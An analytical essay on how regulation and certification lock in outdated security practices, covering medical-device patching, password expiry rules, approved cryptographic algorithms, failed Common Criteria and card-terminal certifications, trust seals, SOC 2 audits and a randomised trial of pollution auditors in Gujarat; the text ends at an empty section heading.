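Makers of medical devices had more freedom to patch than many of them believed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most moderate- and high-risk devices before sale, and changes that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness need another review. In January 2005, FDA guidance on networked devices told makers that a security patch would not usually need another review. The maker itself decides whether a patch needs one, though it must test the patch and record its decision.

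Many people in the industry acted as if the rule were stricter. In 2009 Rodney Joffe, a leader of the industry group fighting the Conficker worm, told a House subcommittee that the group had found the worm on at least 300 critical medical devices from one manufacturer. He said regulations required 90 days' notice before anyone could modify the devices. Three years later David Talbot reported in *MIT Technology Review* that Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, had 664 devices running old versions of Windows. The manufacturers would not update them or let the hospital do so, because of disagreements over whether a change might require FDA review. The hospital was taking one or two devices offline each week to remove malware.

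The FDA has contradicted this belief several times. In 2016 it described routine security patches as device enhancements, which makers generally do not have to report. In a later fact sheet, it treated as a myth the idea that makers can't update devices for cybersecurity. The first step in its October 2017 guidance on software changes is to determine whether the change only strengthens cybersecurity and has no other effect on the device. If so, the maker documents it and needs no new clearance.

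Even a careful company might understandably misread the rule. A maker that wrongly skips a review is selling an unlawfully modified device, whereas before 2023 a maker that patched late was much less likely to be penalized. When a lawyer and an engineer disagree about whether a patch "could significantly affect" safety, waiting looks like the safer choice for the company. The misreading is also convenient, because testing a patch on every model costs money even when the FDA isn't involved.

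Makers that misread the rule and makers that use it as an excuse both tell hospitals that the FDA will not allow the patch, so it is hard to tell them apart. The belief persisted through at least seven years of published guidance to the contrary, which suggests that cost is a large part of the explanation, though some makers may not have read the guidance. The written rule is the least likely cause of delays in ordinary patches, but it could delay a larger repair, such as replacing an operating system in a way that changes how the device performs.

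### WannaCry

On 12 May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware locked computers around the world. It spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. The UK's National Audit Office found in *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* that the attack disrupted about a third of England's hospital and other health trusts. Every infected organisation had unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows, and most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, for which the patch was already available. Most of these were ordinary computers that did not need a device regulator's approval.

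Official reviews found 1,220 infected pieces of diagnostic equipment, about 1% of the health service's total. This count excludes equipment that hospitals disconnected as a precaution. NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, told the auditors that vendors generally managed equipment with Windows XP built in, such as MRI scanners. Trusts could not install updates on this equipment themselves, it said, and vendors' support was often poor.

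This points to the vendors more than to the approval rule, but it doesn't show what effect the FDA's rule had, because English hospitals bought their equipment under European law. The American evidence is thinner. Two months after Microsoft released its patch, Bayer confirmed that two US hospitals had reported infected devices and said it would send out the patch soon. The FDA's guidance would generally have let Bayer send it earlier, though Bayer may have needed some of that time for testing.

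### A duty to patch

In December 2022 Congress required makers of new medical devices to plan for patches as a condition of approval. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act applies to devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Since 29 March 2023, a maker applying to sell such a device has had to give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing flaws after sale and a list of the device's software components. The maker must release patches for known unacceptable flaws on a regular, justified schedule, and for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible.

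Guidance can tell a manufacturer that it may patch, but the manufacturer can still decide not to because of the cost. A legal duty to patch means it has to budget for patches. The duty also makes it harder to claim that the regulator forbids them.

The duty does not cover devices already on the market, which hospitals may keep for a decade or more. It applies to an old device only if the maker changes it enough to need a new application. Some makers may therefore prefer to leave an old design alone, although replacing software that is hard to maintain could save them money in the long run.

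### The harm a bad patch can do

CDT called the reasoning behind the commission's restriction on software changes "sound", because a seemingly innocuous change can have unintended effects. In an infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's vein, such effects can be serious. In 2010 the FDA described a software defect that made a pump register one key press as several, so a nurse who entered 10 millilitres an hour could get 100. The FDA did not attribute this defect to a security patch, but a faulty patch could introduce a similar one, and staff on a busy ward might not notice before the patient came to harm.

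Errors in vote counting can also be hard to see. Before the 2020 election, officials in Antrim County, Michigan, changed some ballot designs but did not load the new files onto every scanner. The first reported results put Joe Biden ahead in a strongly Republican county, which was so implausible that people quickly noticed the error. A hand count of the paper ballots later confirmed the corrected presidential result. A smaller error in a close local race might have gone unnoticed.

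The exposure calculation for encryption modules also applies to voting machines and medical devices, but with different numbers. A ballot scanner that never connects to a network gives attackers fewer chances than a web server does, so delaying a patch briefly for testing adds less risk. An infusion pump on a hospital network may be easier for attackers to reach, but a patch that changes the dose could kill a patient.

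Both regimes now allow for this to some extent. The commission keeps vote-counting logic out of its quick route, and the FDA still expects to review changes that could significantly affect a device's safety. In elections with paper ballots, officials can also count a sample by hand and find an error that the testing missed. An infusion pump has no equivalent safeguard, because the patient has already received the drug by the time anyone checks the total. Code that controls the dose therefore needs more testing before release.

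## Required practices that research had already rejected

The voting machine and encryption rules tied approval to one version of a product. A requirement can also fix a method, so that everyone it covers must keep using that method after researchers have found it inadequate. The rule that people must change their passwords every few months is a good example because its origins, the evidence against it and its slow decline are all documented.

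### How 90 days became the rule

Forced password changes made sense in their original setting. In the *Department of Defense Password Management Guideline*, Brand and Makey (1985) reasoned that a password is more likely to leak the longer it is used, and that nobody may notice the leak. They recommended replacing passwords at least once a year and having a computer generate each one, so that knowing the old password would not help an attacker guess the new one. The same year, the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) issued a federal password standard that gave a change every six months as an example. Most organisations later let people choose their own passwords but kept the expiry date.

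Bill Burr, a manager at NIST, usually gets the blame. In 2003 he wrote an eight-page password appendix to its guidelines on electronic authentication. Burr told the Wall Street Journal, in *The Man Who Wrote Those Password Rules Has a New Tip* (2017), that he was under pressure to publish quickly and had almost no data. NIST's administrators refused to let him see the passwords on their network, so he relied on a white paper from the mid-1980s. "Much of what I did I now regret," he said.

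Burr set an outcome: over the whole life of a password, someone guessing at the login screen should have at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, or 1 in 16,384 for more sensitive systems. The appendix does not recommend changing passwords every 90 days, although press reports such as *Why Your 'Strong' Password Isn't That Strong* (Reilly, 2017) say it does.

Burr used research on ordinary English text to estimate the strength of a password in bits, where each extra bit doubles the work of guessing. The first character counts for 4 bits and the next seven for 2 bits each, with a bonus of 6 bits if the password must include capitals and symbols. An eight-character password that meets this requirement has 4 + 14 + 6 = 24 bits. To keep an attacker's chance of guessing it at or below 1 in 1,024 (2^10), the system can allow at most 2^24 / 2^10 = 2^14, or 16,384, wrong guesses before the password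 changes.

An organisation could stay under that limit by changing passwords often, or by locking accounts for longer after wrong guesses. Cal State San Marcos, a public university in California, gave its staff examples of settings that complied, including a 90-day password life with a 25-minute lock after three failed logins, and a 180-day life with a 50-minute lock. Both allow an attacker 15,552 guesses. By the same arithmetic, a password could last a year if the lock lasted 100 minutes, and Burr's own worked examples included passwords that lasted two years and ten years.

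A 90-day password lifetime was one setting among many, but it is much easier to configure and check than a formula. A US Defense Department control, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *IAIA 1*, simply requires passwords to be changed at least every 90 days.

### What an old password gives away

Burr's arithmetic assumes that an attacker has to start again after each change. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, tested that assumption on passwords that people had chosen themselves. Their university, the University of North Carolina, made everyone change passwords every three months, and it gave them 51,141 password hashes from 10,374 closed accounts, each with 4 to 15 successive passwords. A hash is a scrambled form of a password that a computer stores in place of the original. Nobody can unscramble it directly, but an attacker can guess a password, scramble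 the guess and compare the two hashes.

The researchers first recovered 31,075 of the passwords by guessing. This gave them 7,752 accounts with at least one known password and a later one to attack. For each account, they picked a known password and a later one at random and checked whether small edits would turn the first into the second. An edit might replace a 1 with a 2, capitalise a letter or move the digits to the front. Their program could apply several edits in a row. It was trained on four fifths of the accounts to choose which edits to try first on the rest.

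An attacker who knew an old password and could test guesses on their own computer found the later password for 41% of accounts, in under three seconds each on average. At a login screen, where a few wrong guesses lock the account, the attacker got into 17% of accounts with fewer than five guesses on average. Among people who had edited an old password before, the 41% figure rose to 63%.

The sample leaves out accounts in which the researchers recovered nothing, which makes passwords look weaker than they were. Even if the attack had failed on all of those accounts, the 41% would fall only to about 31%. Often, the later password was also not the next one the user chose. When someone raises a digit by one each quarter, each new password is further from the old one, so the figure for the next password may well be higher.

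By the same numbers, expiry kept the login-screen attacker out of more than four accounts in five. That helps only against an attacker who still needs the password weeks or months later. Someone who copies the files on the first day loses nothing when the password expires. The study also had no comparison group without expiry, so it could not show whether forced changes lead people to choose worse passwords. Zhang and colleagues suggested dropping expiry, perhaps in exchange for requiring much longer passwords. In 2010 that was a reasonable reading of one good study, but a committee that waited for more evidence was not necessarily negligent.

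### The reversal, and the copies that outlived it

British government guidance changed first, in 2015, and NIST's 2017 rewrite largely followed it, according to the security research blog Bentham's Gaze. Paul Grassi, who led the rewrite, had expected a light edit, but the group started from scratch. The new guidelines said organisations should not make people change passwords on a schedule, only when there was evidence of theft. The 2025 revision changed "should not" to "shall not", which in NIST's vocabulary is a prohibition. Burr's bit counts are gone, and NIST's appendix on password strength now relies mainly on length.

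The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which card companies impose on businesses that handle card data, has only partly followed NIST's reversal. Its 2016 version required a password change every 90 days. Version 4.0, released in 2022, five years after the reversal, kept this rule for accounts protected only by a password, as did version 4.0.1 in 2024. A business can avoid the rule by adding a second login factor, such as a code from a phone, or by using software that continuously assesses the risk of each account. It can also propose an alternative safeguard, called a compensating control. These options let a firm with some technical skill stop forcing password changes, but a small shop with an old system may find it easier to keep forcing them.

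Part of the delay comes from copying older standards. IRS Publication 1075 sets the security rules for government agencies that receive federal tax data. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) found that the IRS had copied the technical section of the 2016 edition from older versions of a NIST catalogue of security controls, which NIST had since updated twice. The section included a password expiry rule. The researchers thought the IRS had forced organisations into a worse decision than they might have made on their own.

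A simple model gives an idea of how long such copies can survive. Suppose a committee revises a document every T years. New advice arrives at a random point in the cycle, so it waits T/2 years on average and T years at worst. If an industry standard copies a government catalogue, a customer's contract copies the standard and an auditor's checklist copies the contract, the waits add up:

average delay = (T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + T₄) / 2.

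If the cycles were, for illustration, five, four, three and one years long, the average delay would be 6.5 years and the longest would be 13. An insurer's questionnaire could add another step. These figures are optimistic because they hold only if every committee adopts the new advice at the first opportunity. The card industry's committee could have done so in 2022 but kept a version of the old rule, so timetables can't fully explain the delay.

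Audits also make it safer for an administrator to keep the rule than to drop it early. No auditor will object if the rule stays, though it annoys the staff. Dropping it improves security a little but could lead to a finding at the next audit, and one card industry assessor told Stevens and colleagues that fines run from $5,000 to $100,000 a month until the business complies.

This reasoning is plausible, but little direct testimony supports it. All four compliance experts who worked with Stevens and colleagues had seen auditors use a standard as a line-by-line checklist. In SecurityWeek's *The Hidden Cost of Compliance*, Joshua Goldfarb of the security vendor F5 complains that firms must keep following rules that the regulator has already admitted need changing, but he gives no figures and names no case. Neither Stevens and colleagues nor Goldfarb asked administrators whether they would have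 dropped password expiry if the rules had let them. Many companies adopted expiry even though no standard required it, and many of those probably kept it out of habit.

### An audit of three security standards

Password expiry was one of 148 problems that Stevens and colleagues found when they checked three American standards for security flaws, as if each were a product. Six researchers, with an average of 14 years' experience in security, read the standards line by line. They assumed that an organisation did exactly what the text required and nothing more, and looked for what could go wrong. They kept a problem only if everyone working on that standard agreed, and rated it by how likely and how severe the harm would be.

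| Standard | Requirements | Extremely high risk | High | Moderate | Low | Total problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS Publication 1075 (tax data) | 309 | 2 | 13 | 32 | 34 | 81 |
| PCI DSS 3.2 (card payments) | 851 | 0 | 8 | 22 | 16 | 46 |
| NERC CIP 007-6 (electric grid) | 79 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 21 |

The four outside experts checked 49 of the problems, a selection weighted towards the serious ones. They confirmed 36, thought 10 plausible and rejected 3. All but one of the confirmed problems were in the tax and card standards. The grid expert, who had helped write the grid standards, judged most of the problems there only plausible, partly because companion standards cover some of the gaps.

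Most of the 148 issues are things a standard fails to require. The grid standard, for example, does not make power companies test a patch before installing it on live equipment. This weakness locks nobody in, because companies are still free to test their patches. Officials in New York City's government, where two of the experts worked, had already closed several of the gaps in the tax standard with measures of their own. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) describes this as something organisations do more generally. However, an organisation cannot drop a harmful practice that a standard requires. Password expiry belongs to this much smaller group of issues, so the total of 148 is a poor guide to how common lock-in is.

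A few provisions discouraged good practice without forbidding it. Two clauses in the card standard added audit checks for businesses that had installed certain optional monitoring, so a business could avoid the checks by not installing it. The grid expert saw a similar effect from fines, which can reach $1 million a day and apply even to violations that a company reports itself. A company that looks harder for weaknesses than it has to may therefore be spending money to find violations it can be fined for.

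The researchers then tried to report their findings, but no standard had a channel for doing so. They contacted the IRS nine times in three months and received only automated replies. The organisations that catalogue software vulnerabilities turned them down because a flawed standard isn't software. Several staff at the Department of Homeland Security were interested, but the external affairs office told them to stop communicating. The card industry responded best. Its working group had already made one of the recommended changes in the draft of version 4 and was considering others. The grid expert promised to raise the findings at future meetings, but the next revision was years away.

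### Lists of approved algorithms

Encryption rules can hold back a better method by leaving it off a list. A module with a FIPS 140 certificate may use only NIST-approved algorithms when it runs in its certified mode. This affects password storage, where the damage from a stolen file of hashes depends on how much computation and memory each guess takes. PBKDF2, which NIST recommended in 2010, slows each guess by repeating a calculation many thousands of times, but it needs so little memory that a graphics card can work on thousands of guesses at once. Argon2, which won an open competition in 2015 but is not on NIST's approved list, makes each guess fill a set amount of memory. At 64 megabytes per guess, a card with 24 gigabytes has room for fewer than 400 at a time.

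NIST's 2017 password guidelines recommended a function that uses a lot of memory, yet Argon2, which is such a function, was not on the approved list. In 2023 NIST announced that it would revise its PBKDF2 guidance and consider adding a function of this kind. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security advice for programmers, recommends Argon2 as the first choice and PBKDF2 for those who need FIPS 140 compliance. This is stronger evidence of lock-in than the password expiry case, because the same experts give worse advice to people who must keep a certificate. The harm is probably modest. Administrators can increase the number of repetitions in PBKDF2, and the harm falls on people with weak passwords, because a long random password survives a theft under either method.

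Approved lists also keep out much worse choices. The North Carolina hashes used MD5, a fast old algorithm that NIST had never approved. They also had no salt, the random value that makes each stored password different, so an attacker could test one guess against every account at once. Zhang and colleagues used two computers to recover 61% of the passwords. PBKDF2 with a salt would have made the recovery far slower.

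A list that admitted new algorithms quickly would also have risks. HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures, had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

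They could act that fast because HAWK was not yet a standard and nobody had deployed it. If NIST had approved it and vendors had built it into certified modules, removing it would have required new code and in many cases new certificates. NIST was therefore right to be cautious about HAWK. Its caution is harder to defend for Argon2, which by 2023 had been open to public scrutiny for eight years, although HAWK also shows that surviving review is limited evidence of security. If AI keeps making such attacks easier, NIST will need to remove algorithms from its list quickly as well as add them carefully.

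### The case for prescriptive rules

Outcome-based requirements leave the method open, so they should go out of date more slowly, but the audit of the three standards suggests that they can be too vague. The researchers attributed 100 of the 148 problems to text that left out necessary detail or allowed several readings. A third of the problems in the grid standard involved vague terms such as "when feasible". The tax standard called for a review after any "significant change" without defining the term, so a reviewer could avoid the work by judging every change insignificant.

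Prescriptive rules are also easy to check. An assessor can read a 90-day setting off a screen in a minute, but finding out whether a company's passwords would resist an attack takes skill, time and the kind of data that NIST's administrators would not show Burr. In *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, Choi cites the legal scholar David Thaw's point that regulators check whether firms follow certain practices partly because nobody can measure well whether the practices work. A fixed list also gives a firm with no security staff something definite to do. Hastings, Piersma and Sethumadhavan (2022) dislike checklists, but they accept in *COMMAND* that checklists can bring real improvements and that without any mandate old problems may never be fixed.

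Their alternative is to make vendors spend a fixed share of their resources on security but let the vendors decide how. They simulated attackers and defenders under many conditions. Defenders lost nothing to attackers in about 65% of the scenarios without a mandate, and in about 73% when they had to spend 10% of their assets on security. Such a rule would not go out of date as a password rule does, but it measures only spending. A vendor could comply by adding features that slow the product down and stop very few attacks.

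NIST has moved towards more flexible guidance. Choi recounts that in its first decade of writing computer standards, NIST took an average of three years to develop a standard on its own and five years with an outside standards group. It has since withdrawn nearly all of those standards, and its newer frameworks for cybersecurity and AI are voluntary and allow a wide range of practices. Ohio nevertheless gives businesses that follow such a framework a legal safe harbour against lawsuits over data breaches. Choi doubts that such open-ended documents can settle whether a company took reasonable care.

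Burr's appendix also set an outcome, a maximum chance of a successful guess, but Cal State San Marcos translated it into 90-day and 180-day settings that its staff could use. Somebody will nearly always do this, because administrators need a number to type in and auditors need one to check. The body that sets the outcome might do better to publish the acceptable settings itself and keep them up to date, since it will be the first to know when the reasoning behind a number has failed.

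## Certified products that failed, and who paid for the tests

A laboratory can certify a weak product even when the standard is current and clearly written. Its tests may omit some of the attacks that the product will face. It may also be reluctant to find fault, because in most schemes the product's maker chooses and pays the laboratory. Where certification is compulsory, both problems help keep weak designs on sale.

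### Tapping a card terminal

By 2006, card customers in most British shops put a chip card into a PIN entry device and typed a PIN instead of signing. These devices had to pass security evaluations before the card industry would approve them. In *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) describe tapping two common models, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme.

Each terminal had tamper switches to protect its secret keys if someone opened the case, but the line between the card and the terminal was much less protected. According to a question-and-answer page from the University of Cambridge, the card's details and the customer's PIN crossed that line unencrypted. A thief who recorded them could make a magnetic-stripe copy of the card and withdraw cash from machines that did not check the chip.

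On the Ingenico terminal, a bent paperclip could reach the data line through the compartment for changing SIM cards. On the Dione, the researchers drilled a small hole and pushed in a needle. The attack should have cost $25,000, according to a passage of the paper quoted in ITPro's *Chip and PIN terminals hacked*, but attaching the tap took minutes with some practice. The card industry's own requirements set the $25,000 figure, so on paper the standard did cover this attack, and the evaluators missed it.

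A shorter version of the paper, *Failures of Tamper-Proofing in PIN Entry Devices* (2009), blames the certification process as well as the design. The makers paid the laboratories and the reports were secret, while the cardholders who stood to lose money had no say in either. The banks' trade body described terminals as "Common Criteria evaluated", and few shopkeepers would have known that this differed from "certified". It meant that a laboratory had tested the terminals without oversight from GCHQ, the agency that ran the British certification scheme.

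### Flaws that outlasted dozens of evaluations

The chips in identity cards and login keys go through much stricter tests than card terminals do, but for years those tests failed to catch two flaws in chips from the German company Infineon.

The first, ROCA, affected RSA keys. An RSA public key contains a number N, the product of two large secret primes, and the key is safe as long as nobody can recover the primes from N. Finding large primes is slow on a small chip, so Infineon's library took a shortcut and looked only at numbers of the form

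p = k × M + (65537^a mod M),

where M is the product of the first few dozen primes (2 × 3 × 5 × 7 and so on) and k and a are random. No small prime can divide such a number, which saves the chip a lot of testing. But M is fixed and uses up most of the digits. In a 512-bit key each prime has 256 bits. M accounts for about 219 of them, which leaves roughly 37 bits for k. The choice of a adds about 62 bits. An attacker therefore faces around 99 bits of uncertainty, when a properly random prime of that size would have nearly 250.

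Nemec, Sys and colleagues published the attack in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017). They avoided searching all 99 bits by replacing M with a smaller number, which left fewer values of a to guess, and then using a known mathematical method to find k. They estimated that breaking a 1024-bit key would take at most 97 days on one processor core and cost $40 to $80. A 2048-bit key, the usual size at the time, would cost $20,000 to $40,000.

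The flawed library had been in certified products since 2012 at the latest, so ROCA lasted at least five years. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) links ROCA directly to 16 Common Criteria certificates and identifies another 119 that refer to those 16. The maker of an identity card can build on a certified chip and rely on the chip's evaluation, so many of the 119 probably reflect an earlier laboratory's failure to find the flaw in key generation, not a separate one.

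Infineon said that the German authorities had certified the library without anyone finding a mathematical weakness in it. The evaluators had access to confidential design documents, while the researchers worked only from the keys that the chips produced. Those keys had an unusual structure that anyone could detect from the public half, but it seems that nobody had thought to test for it.

The certificates also did little to help identify other affected products. In June 2017 an Austrian provider's incident memo naming two vulnerable products went to every EU member state. Estonia's government did not realise until early September that about 750,000 of its own identity cards had the same flaw. The Estonian card used a different certified chip with the same library, and following references from the two products in the memo would not have led to it. Janovsky and colleagues could connect them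 only by starting from every chip that contained the library, which took expert knowledge of what the products had in common.

Thomas Roche of the French security firm NinjaLab published the second flaw, EUCLEAK, in September 2024. It affects another signature method, ECDSA, in which each signature needs a fresh secret number and the chip calculates that number's inverse. Infineon's code took slightly longer to calculate the inverse for some numbers than for others. Roche held a probe near the chip of a YubiKey, a popular login device, and recovered the signing key from the timing of the chip's electromagnetic emissions. By Roche's count, the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels.

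Evaluators at those levels look for leaks of this kind, so again the standard covered the threat but the testing missed it. The danger is smaller than with ROCA. An attacker has to take the YubiKey, open it and use about €10,000 worth of equipment, and Roche advised owners that using one was still safer than going without. Infineon had a repaired library by the time Roche published, but as far as Roche knew, it had not yet passed evaluation.

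A certified product can also misuse a certified part. Janovsky and colleagues describe the Athena IDProtect smartcard, whose cryptographic library came with two sets of functions, one secure and one fast. The library's documentation stated that the fast set had no protection against attackers who measure a chip's power use. The card probably called the fast set by mistake. The library's certificate was accurate, but the card's evaluators apparently did not check which functions the card used.

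### What 5,356 certificates reveal

Researchers chose these products because they had failed, so the cases cannot show how often certified products fail. Janovsky and colleagues tried to find out by collecting every Common Criteria certificate on the scheme's public portal, 1,631 active and 3,725 archived. Their software compared each product's name, maker and version with entries in the US National Vulnerability Database. It found at least one known vulnerability for 362 products, about 7% of the total. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, 89% of the matches to product entries were correct.

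The 7% figure understates the failure rate, because the software could find a product entry in the database for only 684 of the 5,356 certificates. More than half of those 684 had a vulnerability, but that share overstates the rate, because a product often gets an entry only after someone reports a flaw in it. The true rate is somewhere between the two, and the method can't narrow the range.

About 41% of the matched vulnerabilities were public before the product was certified. No doubt some makers had patched them by then, but the certification documents often leave this out. The researchers also read 25 maintenance updates, the reports that extend a certificate to a slightly changed product. One covered fixes for three flaws that had been public before the original certification three years earlier. Another left a vulnerable feature in the product and relied on the instructions to keep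 users from switching it on. Several dismissed a flaw as outside the certified boundary and gave the reasons only in a confidential report.

Products rarely seem to lose their certificates because of a flaw. The researchers found 43 certificates that had lasted less than a year, which suggests that someone ended them early. Only two of these certificates were for products with a listed vulnerability.

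The study's most favorable finding for certification concerns assurance levels, the Common Criteria's grades of scrutiny. Janovsky and colleagues used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, to compare each product's level with the flaws that became known while its certificate was valid.

| | Number of flaws | Average severity of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Overall assurance level | −0.02 | −0.28 |
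| Vulnerability assessment | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |

Products certified at higher levels had about as many known flaws as others, but less severe ones. Janovsky and colleagues call the relationship with severity strong, but a correlation of −0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the ranks. Still, the association is real, and one would expect it if closer scrutiny caught some of the worst mistakes.

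It could also have other causes. Makers tend to seek high levels for small, specialised products and lower ones for large products such as operating systems, and the two groups differ in many ways besides the amount of testing. The study has no comparison group of uncertified products, so it cannot show whether certification itself made anything safer. It also leaves smartcards out of this analysis, because their makers seldom report flaws to the public database. The smartcard category had only two distinct vulnerabilities on record, one of them ROCA. Smartcards are among the products that go through the strictest evaluations, so the analysis lacks much of the evidence on whether the highest levels work.

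Makers can influence the result of an evaluation because they write the document that defines what the laboratory will examine. The evaluation of one network camera assumed that attackers could not connect a malicious device to its local network, so the laboratory probably never tested the network connection, where most people would expect an attack. Janovsky and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that some makers deliberately narrow the scope of the evaluation to avoid fixing what lies outside it. They also warn that laboratories have a conflict of interest because makers pay them.

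### The websites that wanted a seal

Website trust seals offer clearer evidence of what happens when a certifier depends on its applicants for money. In the 2000s, many sites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified privacy practices. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman looked up the ratings of more than 500,000 leading websites on SiteAdvisor, a service that automatically tested sites for problems such as spam and unwanted software. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the TRUSTe-certified sites untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest.

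These percentages also imply that an untrustworthy site was roughly 2.2 times as likely to have a seal as a trustworthy site was. The odds that a site was untrustworthy were 5.4 to 94.6 for certified sites and 2.5 to 97.5 for other sites, a ratio of about 2.2. Because few sites had a seal, this ratio of odds is close to the ratio of likelihoods.

Edelman (2006) gave two reasons. First, a well-known shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, while a dubious site can benefit from the reputation that honest sites have given the seal. Second, the issuer could keep dubious sites out with strict rules, but it earns a fee for each certificate and nothing for a rejection. Seals are therefore subject to Akerlof's lemons problem, which certification was supposed to solve.

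TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study and called its own process rigorous. It said that 12% of applicants on average failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Both statements could be true of a lax scheme, since a site could correct its privacy policy and keep sending spam. The study's comparison is still weakened by a difference in scope. TRUSTe certified privacy practices, while SiteAdvisor looked for a wider range of bad behaviour, so a narrow standard may explain part of the gap. Edelman also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

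The published version, *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, found that the difference persisted among complex commercial sites. A competing seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements and did better, which suggests that an issuer can avoid the problem if it is willing to turn applicants away. In 2014 TRUSTe settled a US Federal Trade Commission complaint that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it advertised. Skipped rechecks fit Edelman's account of a lax issuer better than TRUSTe's explanation, because they have nothing to do with how broad the standard was.

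### A shop with 35 known holes

Businesses that take card payments online may have to pass regular scans by an approved company, which they choose and pay themselves. To test these scans, Rahaman, Wang and Yao built an online shop called BuggyCart, in which they could switch 35 known vulnerabilities on or off, and bought scans of it as an ordinary merchant would (*Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, 2019). None of the six scanning services fully followed the card industry's scanning guidelines, and the researchers obtained certificates for the shop while it still had major vulnerabilities.

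They also ran their own lightweight scanner on 1,203 real shopping sites and found that 86% had at least one violation for which they should have lost their compliant status.

The method has a great advantage over studies of public flaws, because the researchers knew exactly what the testers should have found. OpenSSL's broken random number generator, by contrast, passed several hundred tests before anyone knew about the flaw. But BuggyCart cannot show why the scanners missed flaws. A scanning service that fails too many merchants may lose them to a more lenient one, or the software may just have been poor. Six services are also too few to compare strict and lenient sellers.

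### The allegations against Delve

Delve, an American start-up that works between companies and their auditors, sells software that helps the companies obtain SOC 2 reports. In these reports, an accountancy firm gives its opinion on how well a company protects data, and large customers often ask for one before they buy. In 2026, a former client using the pseudonym DeepDelver accused Delve of writing the auditors' conclusions itself and passing them to firms that signed without proper checks.

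DeepDelver's *Delve* (2026) relies mainly on leaked draft reports. Of 494 SOC 2 drafts, 493 contained the same sentence about security software. All 259 drafts of the more demanding type, for which an auditor tests a company's safeguards over several months, had the same conclusion about security incidents, with the same word missing. Some drafts included an auditor's conclusion before the client had filled in its company description.

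Delve denies the accusation. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* states that independent, licensed auditors do the testing and issue the final reports, that the templates come from the auditors, and that similar wording is normal when companies adopt the same controls. In a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, chief executive Karun Kaushik conceded that the company "fell short" of its own standards as it grew. He said Delve had dropped some audit firms, stopped any automation that touched the audits and offered customers free re-audits. He described the leak as a targeted cyberattack and the posts as a mix of fabrication and material taken out of context.

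The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reported both sides without confirming the allegations. The shared wording is consistent with Delve's explanation. A conclusion written before the client's description is harder to explain, but these reports were drafts, and an auditor could in principle have done the work afterwards. Only the final reports and the auditors' working papers could show whether that happened.

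*The Delve Scandal*, a newsletter article, reports that the AI companies Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x announced they were leaving Delve for other providers, although Infinity Compliance reports that Lovable said it is not a Delve customer. None of this is evidence that these companies had poor security or knew of any problem with their reports.

The American Institute of CPAs warned that some accountancy firms were relying too heavily on outside SOC 2 platforms, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), which does not mention Delve. One risk it described was that different clients would get identical reports, sample sizes and test procedures. Accountancy firms already review each other's work, but a copied report looks normal on its own. The institute therefore told reviewers who see warning signs to compare several reports, often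 about five.

### Auditors that polluters could not choose

Trust seals, payment scans and SOC 2 reports all leave some doubt about whether certification failed because the company being certified paid the tester. A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat removes most of that doubt. Gujarat required certain industrial plants to choose and pay a private auditor, who measured their pollution and reported to the state regulator.

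*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports a two-year trial that changed this for a random half of the 473 plants in two heavily polluted regions. The other half kept the old system as a control group. The trial made four changes for the treated plants.

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that one.
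- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
- Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' readings, which the researchers called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Some auditors worked under both systems during the same period and reported more honestly about the plants that had not hired them, so a lack of skill or equipment can't explain the false reports.

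At the end of the trial, treated plants also emitted less than control plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations across pollutants, and the heaviest polluters made most of the cuts. The regulator's limits had not changed, but honest reports presumably made it riskier to exceed them.

The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. A little arithmetic suggests why assigning auditors might not be enough without the back-checks. Let V be the future business that an auditor keeps by reporting a dirty plant as clean, and c the money saved by not measuring properly. If s is the chance of a back-check and L the auditor's loss if it exposes a false report, then lying pays whenever

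V + c > s × L.

Random assignment and central payment bring V close to zero, apart from bribes. They don't reduce c, because an auditor on a flat fee can still skip the visit and invent the readings. Suppose skipping the visit saves the auditor half the fee, and inspectors recheck one plant in five. Honesty is then the better choice only if being caught costs the auditor more than two and a half times the fee.

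### What the Gujarat remedy would fix

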